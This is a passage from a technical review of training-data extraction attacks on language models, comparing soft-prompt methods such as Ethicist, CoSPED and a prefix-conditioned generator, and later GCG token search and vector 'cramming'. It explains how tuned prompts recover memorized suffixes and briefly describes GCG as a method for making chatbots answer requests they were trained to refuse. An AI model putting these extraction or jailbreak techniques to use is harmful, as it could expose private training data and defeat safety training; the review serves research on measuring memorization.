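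Some evidence also suggests that no single trigger controls recall. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) searched GPT-Neo 125M for the connections that keep it reciting a memorized passage. They compared runs that followed a memorized Wikipedia passage with runs that had just left it, and found 14 connections that accounted for most of the difference. Disrupting these connections also reduced recall on web pages from Common Crawl, where the model's rate of choosing the memorized token fell from 90.5% to 4.5%. Restoring them in runs that had left the memorized passage raised the rate only from 5.2% to 23.8%. Different kinds of text may therefore need different triggers. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) is consistent with this, since it describes verbatim recall as entangled with general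 language modeling.

The other explanation is that the prompt fits the kind of text in the benchmark, which seems to consist largely of legal notices. Suppose the model, partway through a license, assigns a probability of 0.48 to a space and 0.45 to the correct line break. Greedy decoding picks the space and fails to reproduce the full suffix. If most of the 14,000 training passages break their lines the way source-code comments do, the prompt can learn to favor line breaks, which will also correct this error in many unseen licenses.

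Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They treat a prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks the model faces. They tested this by training small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a different random bias for each sequence. Such a network normally needs many flips to estimate the bias. With a soft prompt of six vectors, it predicted a coin with a bias of 0.2 about as well as possible from the first flip. Similarly, a prompt could make GPT-Neo more likely to predict a source file's license text before the prefix has made clear that a license is coming.

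The second explanation probably accounts for more of the gain on this benchmark, because the passages seem quite uniform and GPT-Neo has no chat training to undo. Training the prompt on licenses and trying it on memorized emails or novels would test this directly. Ozdayi and colleagues left transfer to other datasets for future work and did not examine which suffixes the prompt had recovered.

They ran plain prefixes through GPT-2, whose training data did not include the Pile, GPT-Neo's public training dataset. The exact-match rate was 0.4% for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 1.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so general knowledge of English and software licenses is not enough to guess these suffixes. GPT-Neo's 45.0% therefore comes almost entirely from memorization. They did not train a prompt for GPT-2, so there is no comparable check on the 9.3 points that the prompt added.

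### Computing the prompt from the prefix

A shared prompt has to suit every passage at once, which can limit how well it works. In the coin experiments, when the target was a mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, no soft prompt made the network predict as well as possible, although changing its weights did. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that no tuned prompt can make a one-layer transformer fit certain datasets in which two examples share a token but need different outputs.

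Wang and colleagues get around this with a generator, a second transformer that reads the prefix and outputs a soft prompt for it. To produce a prompt of $N$ vectors, the generator takes the last $N$ tokens of the prefix, repeating the prefix first if it is too short. It converts these tokens to vectors with its own copy of the target model's lookup table and passes them through a stack of transformer blocks. The target model then receives the resulting vectors followed by the prefix. Training keeps the target model frozen and uses the same loss on the suffix as before, but gradient descent now adjusts the generator's weights.

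The generator's starting values turned out to be critical. With random ones, it never learned to produce usable prompts, and the exact-match rate was 0.0% on all three GPT-Neo models. Wang and colleagues blame the distance between its outputs and the token vectors that the target model normally receives. Their remedy uses the fact that a transformer block adds to its input instead of replacing it. Leaving out a normalization step, the block computes

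$$z = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad y = z + \text{FeedForward}(z)$$

Each of the two added terms ends with multiplication by a matrix. If these two matrices start at zero, both terms are zero and $y = x$, so the untrained generator outputs the prefix's own token vectors.

With 50 vectors and a 50-token prefix, the target model therefore receives roughly the same prefix twice at the start of training. Wang and colleagues tested the doubled prefix as a baseline. Its exact-match rate on GPT-Neo 1.3B was 10.0%, compared with 46.0% for the prefix alone, perhaps because the repetition leads the model to start the prefix a third time. Training raised the generator's rate from about 10% to 65.1%.

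Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten models from three families. They tested GPT-Neo and Pythia on passages from the GPT-Neo benchmark, and StarCoderBase, a family of code models, on 40,000 sequences of Java, C#, Go and SQL from its training data. They kept the training and test passages separate and used prompts of 50 vectors.

| Model | No prompt | Shared prompt | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
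| GPT-Neo 125M | 18.9% | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 46.0% | 53.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 54.0% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.6% | 31.8% | 51.3% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 41.6% | 49.7% | 61.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 51.7% | 58.5% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 56.1% | 64.8% | 70.2% |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 6.2% | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| StarCoderBase 3B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| StarCoderBase 7B | 9.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

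On GPT-Neo 1.3B, the generator beat the shared prompt by 11.9 points and the prefix alone by 19.1. The largest relative gain over the prefix alone was 123%, on GPT-Neo 125M. (The abstract gives 112.75%, but the rates in the paper's table work out to 122.75%.) On code, the generator beat the shared prompt by only about one point, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so those gains are less certain.

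To test whether the improvement came merely from a larger trainable network, they fed the generator the same fixed tokens for every passage. The generator then produced a single shared prompt and lost its advantage. Its extraction rate on GPT-Neo 2.7B was 63.0%, slightly below the 64.1% of an ordinary shared prompt. The improvement therefore depends on giving the generator the prefix.

### Whether the generator supplies the text itself

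Xiong and colleagues cite these results as a sign of how much memorized content a suitable prompt can uncover. But the generator is itself a network trained on passages from the benchmark and could have memorized some of them.

The network that computes a prompt from each prefix has enough parameters that it could store all 15,000 suffixes in the benchmark many times over. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, its copy of the lookup table alone has about 103 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a shared prompt of 50 vectors, and a transformer block of the usual proportions adds about 50 million more.

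The training and test passages probably share some text, because a random split can put one copy of a license in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. Memorizing training passages could therefore help the generator on the test. It could learn from the first copy which clause comes next, recognize the second copy by its prefix, and encode the next clause in the soft prompt. The target model would only have to decode that clause from the prompt, and the result would count as extraction. A shared prompt has less scope for this because it is the same for every prefix.

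The fixed-input experiment doesn't show whether the generator stores text. A generator that stores text needs the prefix to select which text to supply, so withholding the prefix would remove the advantage whether or not the generator stores text.

The pattern across model sizes is more informative. Larger models have memorized more, so if a prompt only helps a model recall text, it should recover a larger share of the suffixes that the plain prefix misses in those models. The shared prompt's net share does rise with size, from 6% to 13% to 22% across the three GPT-Neo models and from 11% to 20% in Pythia. The generator recovers between 29% and 36% in all seven models, with no upward trend in Pythia. This is consistent with some of the help coming from the generator's own knowledge, but the generator could also be better than a shared prompt at cueing weakly memorized text in small models.

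In the largest models, the generator may supply very little information. On Pythia 6.9B, it raised the exact-match rate by 5.4 points over the shared prompt, but the average loss on the true suffixes was almost the same (0.062, compared with 0.063 for the shared prompt). A prompt that contained whole suffixes should have lowered the loss much more. The generator may mostly help the model choose between similar texts it has already memorized, such as different versions of a license.

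Wang and colleagues ran no test that would separate the two sources. One such test would be to train the same generator for a model that never saw the passages, such as GPT-2, which uses the same tokens as GPT-Neo. Any gain with that model could not come from recall of the Pile. Another would be to keep all copies of a license on the same side of the split.

A third check is to give the target model random weights, so that it has nothing to recall. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which used learned prefixes to find out what linguistic information GPT-2 contains, did this. With random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, so most of their success with the real model came from the model rather than the prefixes. This may not hold for other prompts, since Genewein and colleagues found that soft prompts could make even untrained transformers predict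 coin flips well.

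## Loss smoothing: Ethicist and its 2025 successor

Ozdayi and colleagues trained their shared prompt on a loss that counts every suffix token equally, but a single wrong token in 50 fails the exact-match test. *Ethicist*, which Zhexin Zhang, Jiaxin Wen and Minlie Huang of Tsinghua University published in July 2023, also trains one shared prompt. It adds a second loss that concentrates on the least probable tokens of each suffix, and a new way to rank the candidates. *CoSPED*, by three researchers at ST Engineering in Singapore, adds several more losses. It came out in 2025 and appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026.

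### Extra weight for the hardest tokens

Let $v$ be the soft prompt, $p$ the prefix and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the true suffix. The first loss is the average over all suffix tokens, as in ordinary prompt tuning:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid v, p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

At every training step, the program also finds the $N$ suffix tokens with the highest loss. Call this set $H$. The second loss is the average over those tokens alone, and training minimizes a weighted sum of the two:

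$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in H} \log P(s_t \mid v, p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}), \qquad L = L_{\text{avg}} + \alpha L_{\text{smooth}}$$

Zhang, Wen and Huang used $N = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. With 50 tokens in a suffix, an ordinary token has a weight of 1/50 = 0.02, and each of the five hardest has 0.02 + 0.7/5 = 0.16, eight times as much. Together, the five have 47% of the total weight. During training, once a hard token improves, another takes its place.

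They trained a prompt of 100 vectors for GPT-Neo 1.3B on 12,600 prefix-suffix pairs from the benchmark, and kept 1,400 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Training ran for up to 20 passes through the data and stopped early if progress stalled. Each experiment took less than 20 hours on one GPU.

### Whether even probabilities help

*Ethicist* justifies the extra loss by arguing that a suffix can have a high total probability and still be hard to sample, because one of its tokens has a low probability. This can't happen with unrestricted sampling, where the chance of drawing the suffix is the product of its token probabilities, which can't exceed the smallest of them. For example, sampling produces a 50-token suffix about once in four attempts whether 49 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has 0.25, or all 50 have a probability of 0.9727.

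Having even token probabilities across a suffix matters when the decoding rule discards tokens. Cooper and colleagues define the probability of a suffix under such a rule as the product of its adjusted token probabilities. A discarded token has an adjusted probability of zero, so a suffix that contains one cannot be drawn.

*Ethicist* samples with top-p at 0.7. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.25 and a wrong one has 0.72. The wrong token reaches the threshold by itself, so top-p discards all others. The program will never draw the correct token, no matter how many candidates the attacker requests or how high the model's probabilities are for the other 49 correct tokens.

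Now suppose that training raises the correct token to 0.35 and lowers the wrong one to 0.62. Top-p keeps both, and the program picks the correct token 0.35/0.97 = 36% of the time. The full probability of the suffix rises by a factor of 1.4. Raising ten other tokens from 0.90 to 0.93 would have increased that probability and lowered the average loss by almost as much, but the program still could not have generated the suffix. The smoothing loss gives more weight to the first improvement.

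*Ethicist*'s temperature of 0.8 makes the top-p cutoff stricter if the program applies the temperature first. With only two possible tokens, top-p then discards the second once the first has a probability of about 0.66 before temperature scaling.

Greedy decoding is stricter still, because it keeps only the most likely token at each position. Hayes and colleagues give a Pythia 12B example in which the correct token was the most likely at 49 of the 50 suffix positions and the second most likely at the 37th. Greedy decoding picked the wrong token there and did not return to the correct suffix. Top-k sampling with k = 40 produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

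The smoothing loss therefore suits the decoding rule, though not for the reason its inventors gave. If it works by bringing back tokens that top-p sampling would otherwise discard, it should raise candidate coverage. Zhang, Wen and Huang did not compare coverage with and without it, so this mechanism is plausible but untested. Some of the extra weight on hard tokens is probably wasted, because a shared prompt can't supply a token such as the year in a copyright notice.

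### Calibrated confidence

For each test prefix, the attack draws 100 suffixes and groups the identical ones. If suffix $T_i$ came up $r_i$ times and the model gives it a probability of $P(T_i)$, its confidence score is

$$C(T_i) = \frac{r_i\,P(T_i)}{\sum_j r_j\,P(T_j)}$$

The sum runs over all the distinct suffixes drawn for that prefix. Here is an invented case with two of them:

| Suffix | Probability | Times drawn | Product | Confidence |
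|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 40 | 14.4 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 60 | 18.0 | 0.56 |

Ranking by probability would put A first, but ranking by confidence score puts B first. The counts and probabilities can disagree because top-p affects only the counts. Suppose the two suffixes diverge at a token where B's token has a probability of 0.6 and A's has 0.4. Ignoring temperature, top-p keeps both and draws them in that ratio. If B then contains six or seven tokens with probabilities of about 0.9, they roughly halve its probability but don't reduce how often it is drawn, because top-p discards the alternatives at each of those steps.

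*Ethicist* includes a real case of this kind, in which the correct suffix had a higher loss than a wrong one but came up 74 times in 100. The least probable token in the correct suffix had a probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.1 in the wrong one.

The score also makes suffixes for different prefixes easier to compare, because dividing by the total for the same prefix removes the advantage that common words have over rare ones.

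Zhang, Wen and Huang meant the score to be read as the probability that the suffix is correct, but their figures show that it is too high. Correct predictions had an average confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.67. 63% of the predictions were correct, but the average confidence across all of them was about 0.85. One reason the score is too high is that the formula ignores the possibility that every candidate is wrong, so a wrong suffix gets a confidence of exactly 1 if all 100 draws agree on it.

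### What each part adds

*Ethicist* reports the effect of removing each part, with averages and standard deviations over three random seeds:

| Version of the attack | Exact-match rate | Recall at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 62.8% ± 0.5 | 53.8% ± 0.5 |
| Without smoothing | 61.2% ± 0.3 | 52.4% ± 0.5 |
| Without calibration | 62.3% ± 0.6 | 47.5% ± 1.3 |
| Without smoothing or calibration | 60.8% ± 0.6 | 44.6% ± 0.8 |
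| Without prompt tuning | 50.9% | 38.0% |
| Without any of the three | 51.3% | 32.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary prompt tuning, which adds 9.5 points to the exact-match rate without smoothing or calibration. Smoothing adds 1.6 points with calibration and 1.5 without it. Zhang, Wen and Huang got a similar gain, from 60.8% to 62.4%, by ranking the unsmoothed prompt's candidates by their perplexity relative to that from a second language model.

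Calibration improves the choice among candidates for one prefix by only half a point. It helps more in deciding which of the chosen suffixes to trust. With calibration, 538 correct suffixes rank ahead of the 100th error, compared with 475 without it.

In December 2025, Al Sahili and colleagues found the same pattern on this benchmark without a tuned prompt. They tried ten alternatives to ranking by likelihood, and the most successful raised the exact-match rate from 50.8% to 51.0% with their best sampling settings. The choice of score mattered more for telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Likelihood ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 82.6% of the time, while a score that compares the suffix's likelihood with and without the prefix did so 87.9% of the time.

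A trained classifier may rank suffixes better than the confidence formula. Without prompt tuning, calibrated confidence ranked 380 correct suffixes ahead of the 100th error, while Al-Kaswan and colleagues' classifier ranked 405. Zhang, Wen and Huang also had thousands of solved examples but used them only to train the prompt. They suggest trainable confidence estimates as future work.

With the tuned prompt, the true suffix was among the 100 candidates for 69% of prefixes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had reached 66.9% without a tuned prompt, using a different sampling method and probably different test prefixes. The exact-match rates differ more, at 62.8% with the tuned prompt and 49.8% for Al-Kaswan and colleagues. The tuned prompt may therefore help more by ranking the true suffix first than by bringing out passages that repeated sampling could never reach.

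### Decoding, model size and suffix length

*Ethicist* also tested its tuned prompt with four decoding methods:

| Decoding method | Exact-match rate | Recall at 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 58.7% ± 0.6 | 47.1% ± 1.1 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 64.5% ± 0.9 | 47.9% ± 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 62.7% ± 0.6 | 50.8% ± 0.6 |
| Top-p at 0.7 | 62.8% ± 0.5 | 53.8% ± 0.5 |

Beam search found the most suffixes but ranked them poorly, because it is deterministic and provides no counts for the confidence formula. Zhang, Wen and Huang chose top-p sampling as a compromise. An attacker who only wants as many correct suffixes as possible would choose beam search.

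Most of the benefit of sampling comes from the first few candidates. *Ethicist*'s results improved quickly up to 10 candidates per prefix and slowly from 10 to 100. Without a tuned prompt, Al Sahili and colleagues got 45.0% with one candidate, 50.1% with 10 and 51.1% with 100.

The exact-match rate rose with every increase in model size, from 125 million parameters to 6 billion, and the tuned prompt beat the untuned attacks on all four models. Al Sahili and colleagues report untuned rates of 19.8% for GPT-Neo 125M, 50.8% for 1.3B, 58.7% for 2.7B and 70.6% for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. With the tuned prompt, the 1.3B model's rate was 62.8%, higher than the untuned rate for the 2.7B model.

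The success rate falls as the suffix gets longer, but the decline slows. When *CoSPED* reran the attack, the first 5 tokens were correct for 84.2% of prefixes, the first 10 for 78.1%, the first 25 for 70.4%, the first 40 for 65.9% and all 50 for 61.2%. Nearly 16% of attempts failed within the first five tokens, and fewer than 5% in the last ten.

### CoSPED's additional losses

*CoSPED* keeps the frozen model, the shared prompt of 100 vectors and the smoothing loss. Its authors, Yang, Fok and Thing, tested 16 combinations of that loss with four others. One of these, focal loss, comes from research on object detection in images. It replaces the average loss and multiplies each token's contribution by a factor that shrinks as the token becomes more probable:

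$$L_{\text{focal}} = -\frac{0.6}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (1 - q_t)^2 \log q_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$. The factor $(1 - q_t)^2$ is 0.0025 for a token at 0.95 and 0.5625 for a token at 0.25, so tokens that are already nearly certain have very little effect on the prompt's training.

The other three are new and go on top of the average or focal loss.

**Dynamic loss** is a variant of smoothing in which the number of hard tokens depends on the average loss. It uses five tokens when the average loss is at most 0.1, and above that

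$$k = 5 + 5\,(L_{\text{avg}} - 0.1)$$

This rule changes little in practice. An average loss of 0.3, or a typical token probability of 74%, raises the number of tokens from five to six. The number reaches ten only at an average loss of 1.1, or a typical probability of 33%.

**Additive loss** gives extra weight to tokens that the model often got wrong during training. Yang, Fok and Thing found that most of these were common tokens.

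**Common loss** gives extra weight to the most frequent 10% of the vocabulary, about 5,000 tokens. These tokens probably make up most of ordinary text, so this loss largely repeats the average loss.

*CoSPED* reports an exact-match rate for each combination, which makes it possible to isolate each change by comparing eight pairs of combinations that are otherwise identical:

| Change | Average effect | Range over eight pairs |
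|---|---|---|
| Adding additive loss | +1.3 points | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| Adding common loss | −0.4 points | −1.8 to +0.6 |
| Dynamic loss instead of smoothing | −0.5 points | −1.4 to +0.3 |
| Focal loss instead of average loss | −0.2 points | −1.7 to +0.9 |

Only additive loss helped in every pair. The best combination reached 64.9% using focal, smoothing and additive loss, without the other two new losses. *CoSPED* reports that adding dynamic loss to the average loss gives an improvement of 0.8 points, but its rates rise from 61.2% to 63.0%, a gain of 1.8 points. Smoothing did nearly as well, at 62.7%.

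Additive loss may work by fitting the prompt to the layout of software licenses, if spaces and line breaks are among the common tokens that the model gets wrong. This is a guess, because *CoSPED* does not list the tokens.

### Choosing a suffix by token diversity

The decoding method in *CoSPED* generates several candidates and considers them in groups of three. For each candidate, it divides the number of distinct tokens by the total number of tokens, and it keeps the candidate whose ratio is closest to 0.7. For example, a 50-token suffix with 35 distinct tokens has a ratio of exactly 0.7.

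The rule does not use the prefix or the model's probabilities. If two candidates differ only in that one has a space where the other has a line break, and both tokens occur elsewhere in the suffix, they have the same number of distinct tokens and the rule can't separate them. Small layout differences like this occur in the benchmark. Yang, Fok and Thing call the method self-consistency decoding, after a technique for reasoning problems that picks the answer that the most samples agree on. Unlike the counts in *Ethicist*, their rule does not measure agreement.

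The method reached 64.2%, compared with 62.3% for top-p sampling and 64.5% for beam search. It took 13.4 milliseconds per generation, while beam search took 18.7. It isn't clear that the diversity rule produced these results, because the candidates can come from beam search and Yang, Fok and Thing did not compare the rule with a random choice among the same candidates.

### Whether gains of one to three points are meaningful

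*CoSPED* reports 65.2% for its full attack, compared with 62.3% for *Ethicist* and 54.3% for the prompt of Ozdayi and colleagues. The two comparison figures match numbers in the earlier papers to the decimal, so they probably come from there. Neither is the best result that the earlier attack achieved. The 62.3% leaves out calibrated confidence, and the 54.3% uses greedy decoding. With beam search, both attacks come closer:

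| Earlier attack | Figure in *CoSPED*'s comparison | *CoSPED*'s lead | Result with beam search | *CoSPED*'s lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethicist* | 62.3% | 2.9 points | 64.5% | 0.7 points |
| Ozdayi and colleagues | 54.3% | 10.9 points | 61.4% | 3.8 points |

The beam search result for *Ethicist* has a standard deviation of 0.9 points over three seeds, so *CoSPED*'s lead of 0.7 points is too small to show that it extracts more.

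*CoSPED* reports a result of 65.2% ± 0.2. Its loss experiments average five runs, but it lists only one random seed, 42. If every run used that seed, the runs would differ only through small numerical effects, and the ± 0.2 would understate how much the result depends on chance. The attack's results vary more across the paper's experiments with 100 vectors and 50-token prefixes on GPT-Neo 1.3B, from 63.9% to 65.2%, though these experiments do not all use the same data.

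Repeated training also doesn't measure the uncertainty from the choice of test passages, which adds a margin of error of about 3 points. Comparing two prompts on the same passages is more precise, because only the passages that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. The precision depends on how many of these disagreements there are. Smoothing's gain of 1.6 points amounts to 16 passages. For a single pair of runs, a lead of 16 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the two prompts disagreed on fewer than about 67 passages. A lead of 29 would be significant with up to about 219 disagreements. Neither paper reports the number of disagreements.

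Some evidence suggests that the small gains are real. The effect of smoothing in *Ethicist* is several times larger than variation between seeds would explain. *CoSPED* reports a similar gain, from 61.2% to 62.7%, although its starting figure is identical to that in *Ethicist* and may not be an independent measurement. Additive loss helped in all eight comparisons, and *CoSPED* outperformed its own reruns of *Ethicist* at all nine tested combinations of prompt length and prefix length.

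But all these comparisons use the same benchmark, and many use the same test passages, so they aren't independent confirmations. The best of the 16 combinations also seems to have been chosen using the test passages, which would favor a lucky one. Other changes that should have been harmless shifted the results by similar amounts. When Yang, Fok and Thing lengthened the prompt from 100 vectors to 150, their exact-match rate fell from 64.5% to 62.1%, even though a longer prompt has more parameters to train.

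Smoothing and additive loss therefore probably add about a point each on this benchmark, compared with roughly 10 points from ordinary prompt tuning. Nobody has shown that smoothing or additive loss helps with other kinds of text.

### Pythia and the untested architectural explanation

*CoSPED* also attacked Pythia 1.4B, which was trained on the same public dataset as GPT-Neo, and reached 51.7% with 100 vectors. It concludes that Pythia is more resistant to soft prompts and attributes this to its architecture. Pythia encodes token positions differently, lets every layer attend to the whole text, and runs two parts of each layer in parallel. Yang, Fok and Thing did not test any of these features, which would require comparing models that differ in only one of them. They also cite Pythia's larger intermediate layers, but these have the same width as GPT-Neo 1.3B's, 8,192.

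Results from other teams make the explanation unlikely:

| Attack | GPT-Neo 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Sahili and colleagues, no soft prompt | 50.8% | 48.9% | 1.9 points |
| Wang and colleagues, no soft prompt | 46.0% | 41.6% | 4.4 points |
| Wang and colleagues, shared prompt | 53.2% | 49.7% | 3.5 points |
| *CoSPED* | 64.5% | 51.7% | 12.8 points |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a shared prompt added 8.1 points on Pythia and 7.2 on GPT-Neo. The larger gain on Pythia suggests that its architecture does not block soft prompts. Wang and colleagues' generator, which computes a prompt from each prefix, reached 61.7% on Pythia 1.4B a year before *CoSPED*.

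Part of the difference between the models may come from how the organizers built the benchmark. Google Research selected passages whose suffix "the model" reproduces exactly when given a long enough prefix, and the contest's target was GPT-Neo 1.3B. If Google Research also used GPT-Neo 1.3B to select the passages, that model has memorized all of them by design, while Pythia may not have. But the other teams used passages from the same benchmark and found differences of only 2 to 4 points, so selection can't account for most of the 12.8-point difference.

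The data conversion is a more likely cause. The benchmark stores its passages as GPT-2 tokens, which GPT-Neo also uses, but Pythia has a different tokenizer. Yang, Fok and Thing padded the inputs to make them fit. Padding can interfere with the attack if the model treats it as text, and 50 Pythia tokens may cover a different stretch of the passage than 50 GPT-2 tokens. Rerunning the attack on passages prepared for Pythia's tokenizer from the start would show whether the conversion is the cause.

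### Moving a learned prompt to another model

A soft prompt works only with models whose vectors are the same length as the prompt's, so an attacker normally has to train a new one for each model. Yang, Fok and Thing tried two ways to avoid this when moving a prompt from GPT-Neo 1.3B to GPT-Neo 2.7B. The first replaced each learned vector with the nearest real token, which would also have turned the soft prompt into a hard prompt that anyone could type. The second used a linear layer to convert the vectors to the larger model's size. Both made extraction worse. The exact-match rate fell from 59.0% with the larger model alone to 38.4% with the nearest tokens and 35.4% with the converted vectors.

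The tokens nearest to the learned prompt's vectors were the first 100 entries in the vocabulary, in order. Training probably started from those tokens' vectors and moved each one only a short distance. A string of arbitrary tokens tends to hurt extraction, as Wang and colleagues found when they put the first 50 vocabulary entries before each prefix. Rounding each vector to the nearest token removed the small shifts that made the learned prompt effective.

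## Prompts fitted to a single text, and whether they carry it

A per-target prompt is optimized to produce one text that its maker already has, so it can't reveal new text. It can still serve as a test, for example when a publisher wants to show that a model contains one of its articles. The test is valid only if the text comes from the model's weights, not from the prompt.

### Searching for real tokens with gradients

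A hard prompt is better evidence than a soft one because anyone can check it. But gradient descent can't produce one directly, and rounding a finished soft prompt to the nearest real tokens made extraction worse in *CoSPED*. Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, keeps the prompt made of real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to decide which token swaps to try. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced it to make chatbots answer requests they had been trained to refuse.

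With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about a million possible single-token swaps, too many to test by running the model on each. The gradient gives a cheap estimate of them all. If $L$ is the loss on the target text and $e_{x_i}$ is the vector of the token now at position $i$, then replacing that token with $v$ changes the loss by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (e_v - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_i}} L$$

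The estimate is accurate only for small moves, and exchanging one token for another is a large one. The program therefore uses it to draw up a shortlist, and each round has three steps:

1. The program computes the gradient at every position and lists the most promising replacements for each token.
2. It makes a batch of copies of the prompt and changes one randomly chosen token in each, picking the replacement at random from that position's list.
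3. It runs the model on every copy and keeps the copy with the lowest loss.

The rounds continue until the model produces the target or the budget runs out. The finished prompts are usually gibberish, with word fragments from several languages.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Finding a prompt that produces a text is not enough, since "repeat the following sentence" would do it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed looking at the prompt's length. A prompt that quotes the whole text has at least as many tokens as the text, so they ask whether a shorter one exists. For a model $M$ with greedy decoding and a target text $y$, the adversarial compression ratio is

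$$\text{ACR}(M, y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}, \qquad x^* = \arg\min_x |x| \;\text{ such that }\; M(x) = y$$

where the bars count tokens. They call a text memorized if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set at 1 for their experiments. Their opening example is a 12-token version of "To be or not to be, that is the question", which a four-token prompt produces, for a ratio of 3. A 20-token sentence whose shortest prompt has 25 tokens would score 0.8 and not count as memorized.

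Nobody can try every prompt, so a search procedure called MiniPrompt runs GCG at different prompt lengths. It starts with five random tokens and gives GCG 200 rounds. After a failure, it restarts with five more tokens and 20% more rounds. After a success, it restarts with one token fewer. Suppose that GCG can find prompts of seven or more tokens for a 12-token text. MiniPrompt fails at five tokens, succeeds at ten, nine, eight and seven, fails at six, and stops. The ratio of text length to prompt length is 12/7, or about 1.7.

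GCG may not find the shortest prompt, so a measured ratio is a lower bound on the true one. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, a search on one graphics card took a few minutes for texts that compress well and up to about 10 hours for texts that don't.

### Which texts compressed

Schwarzschild and colleagues tried the measure on several kinds of text with Pythia 1.4B, whose training data is public:

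| Text | Share with a ratio above 1 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 47% | 1.17 |
| ChatGPT's paraphrases of those quotations | 11% | 0.68 |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | Some | Between quotations and news |
| News sentences from November 2023 | 0% | Below 1 |
| Random token strings | 0% | Below 1 |

This is the order one would expect from a measure of memorization. Larger Pythia models also compressed more of the quotations. To check that the pattern did not depend on GCG, the team replaced it with a search that swaps tokens at random and ignores gradients. That search found slightly longer prompts but gave the same ordering. However, far fewer texts counted as memorized under a stricter threshold, which required each text to compress better than it does with SMAZ, an ordinary compression program for short strings.

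The random strings are a weaker check than they seem. With greedy decoding, each prompt produces exactly one output. There are about $V^{n-1}$ prompts shorter than $n$ tokens and $V^n$ strings of $n$ tokens, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt in any model. Finding none among 100 was therefore almost certain, and it is little evidence of how the measure treats ordinary language.

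The news sentences are a better check, because they are ordinary prose that Pythia can't have seen. The paraphrases are a problem for the measure, because 11 in 100 compressed even though ChatGPT wrote them years after Pythia's training data was collected. Some may have compressed because they kept most of the wording of a quotation the model had memorized. But of all the texts in the study, the paraphrases are the closest to a set of unmemorized sentences that match the quotations in subject and style.

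One of the compressible Wikipedia sentences is "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." Schwarzschild and colleagues describe such sentences as strings that appear many times on the internet. This one also seems to follow a template that Wikipedia uses for many historic buildings, so a model that had learned the template would need little more than the name to produce the sentence, even without having memorized it.

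### Learned vectors that hold whole texts

A soft prompt can itself supply the text that a model outputs. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used prompt tuning to fit a single vector to each text, in up to 5,000 steps, until the frozen model could predict the text from that vector.

They used three kinds of text. One was a collection of old books called PG-19, which is part of Pythia's training data. Another was fan fiction that appeared online after October 2024, too late for any of the models. The last consisted of words drawn at random from a list of 100,000. These are the longest texts, in tokens, that a single vector could hold:

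| Model | Old books | New fan fiction | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

The models reproduced the books no better than the fan fiction. Nearly 800 tokens of random words can't have come from memory either, so the vector must have supplied them. More vectors hold more text, and Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens with 16 vectors.

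These lengths need correcting because Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reconstructed if the model got 99% of the tokens right when given the correct preceding tokens at every step. In real generation, an early mistake ruins the rest. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Progressive Cramming* with 1,568 tokens on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 99.96% with the correct preceding tokens but averaged only 40% with greedy decoding. The standard deviation was 49 points, which suggests that most texts came out either almost whole or hardly at all.

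Tarasov and colleagues then changed the procedure to fit the vector to the first token and add the rest one at a time, adjusting the vector after each addition until the reconstruction is perfect again. The procedure stops when it can no longer reach a perfect reconstruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without error under greedy decoding. Restricting the vector to a learned space with fewer dimensions raised the average to 1,697. The original claim therefore holds, and for Pythia 1.4B the corrected length of 430 tokens is more than twice what Kuratov and colleagues had found.

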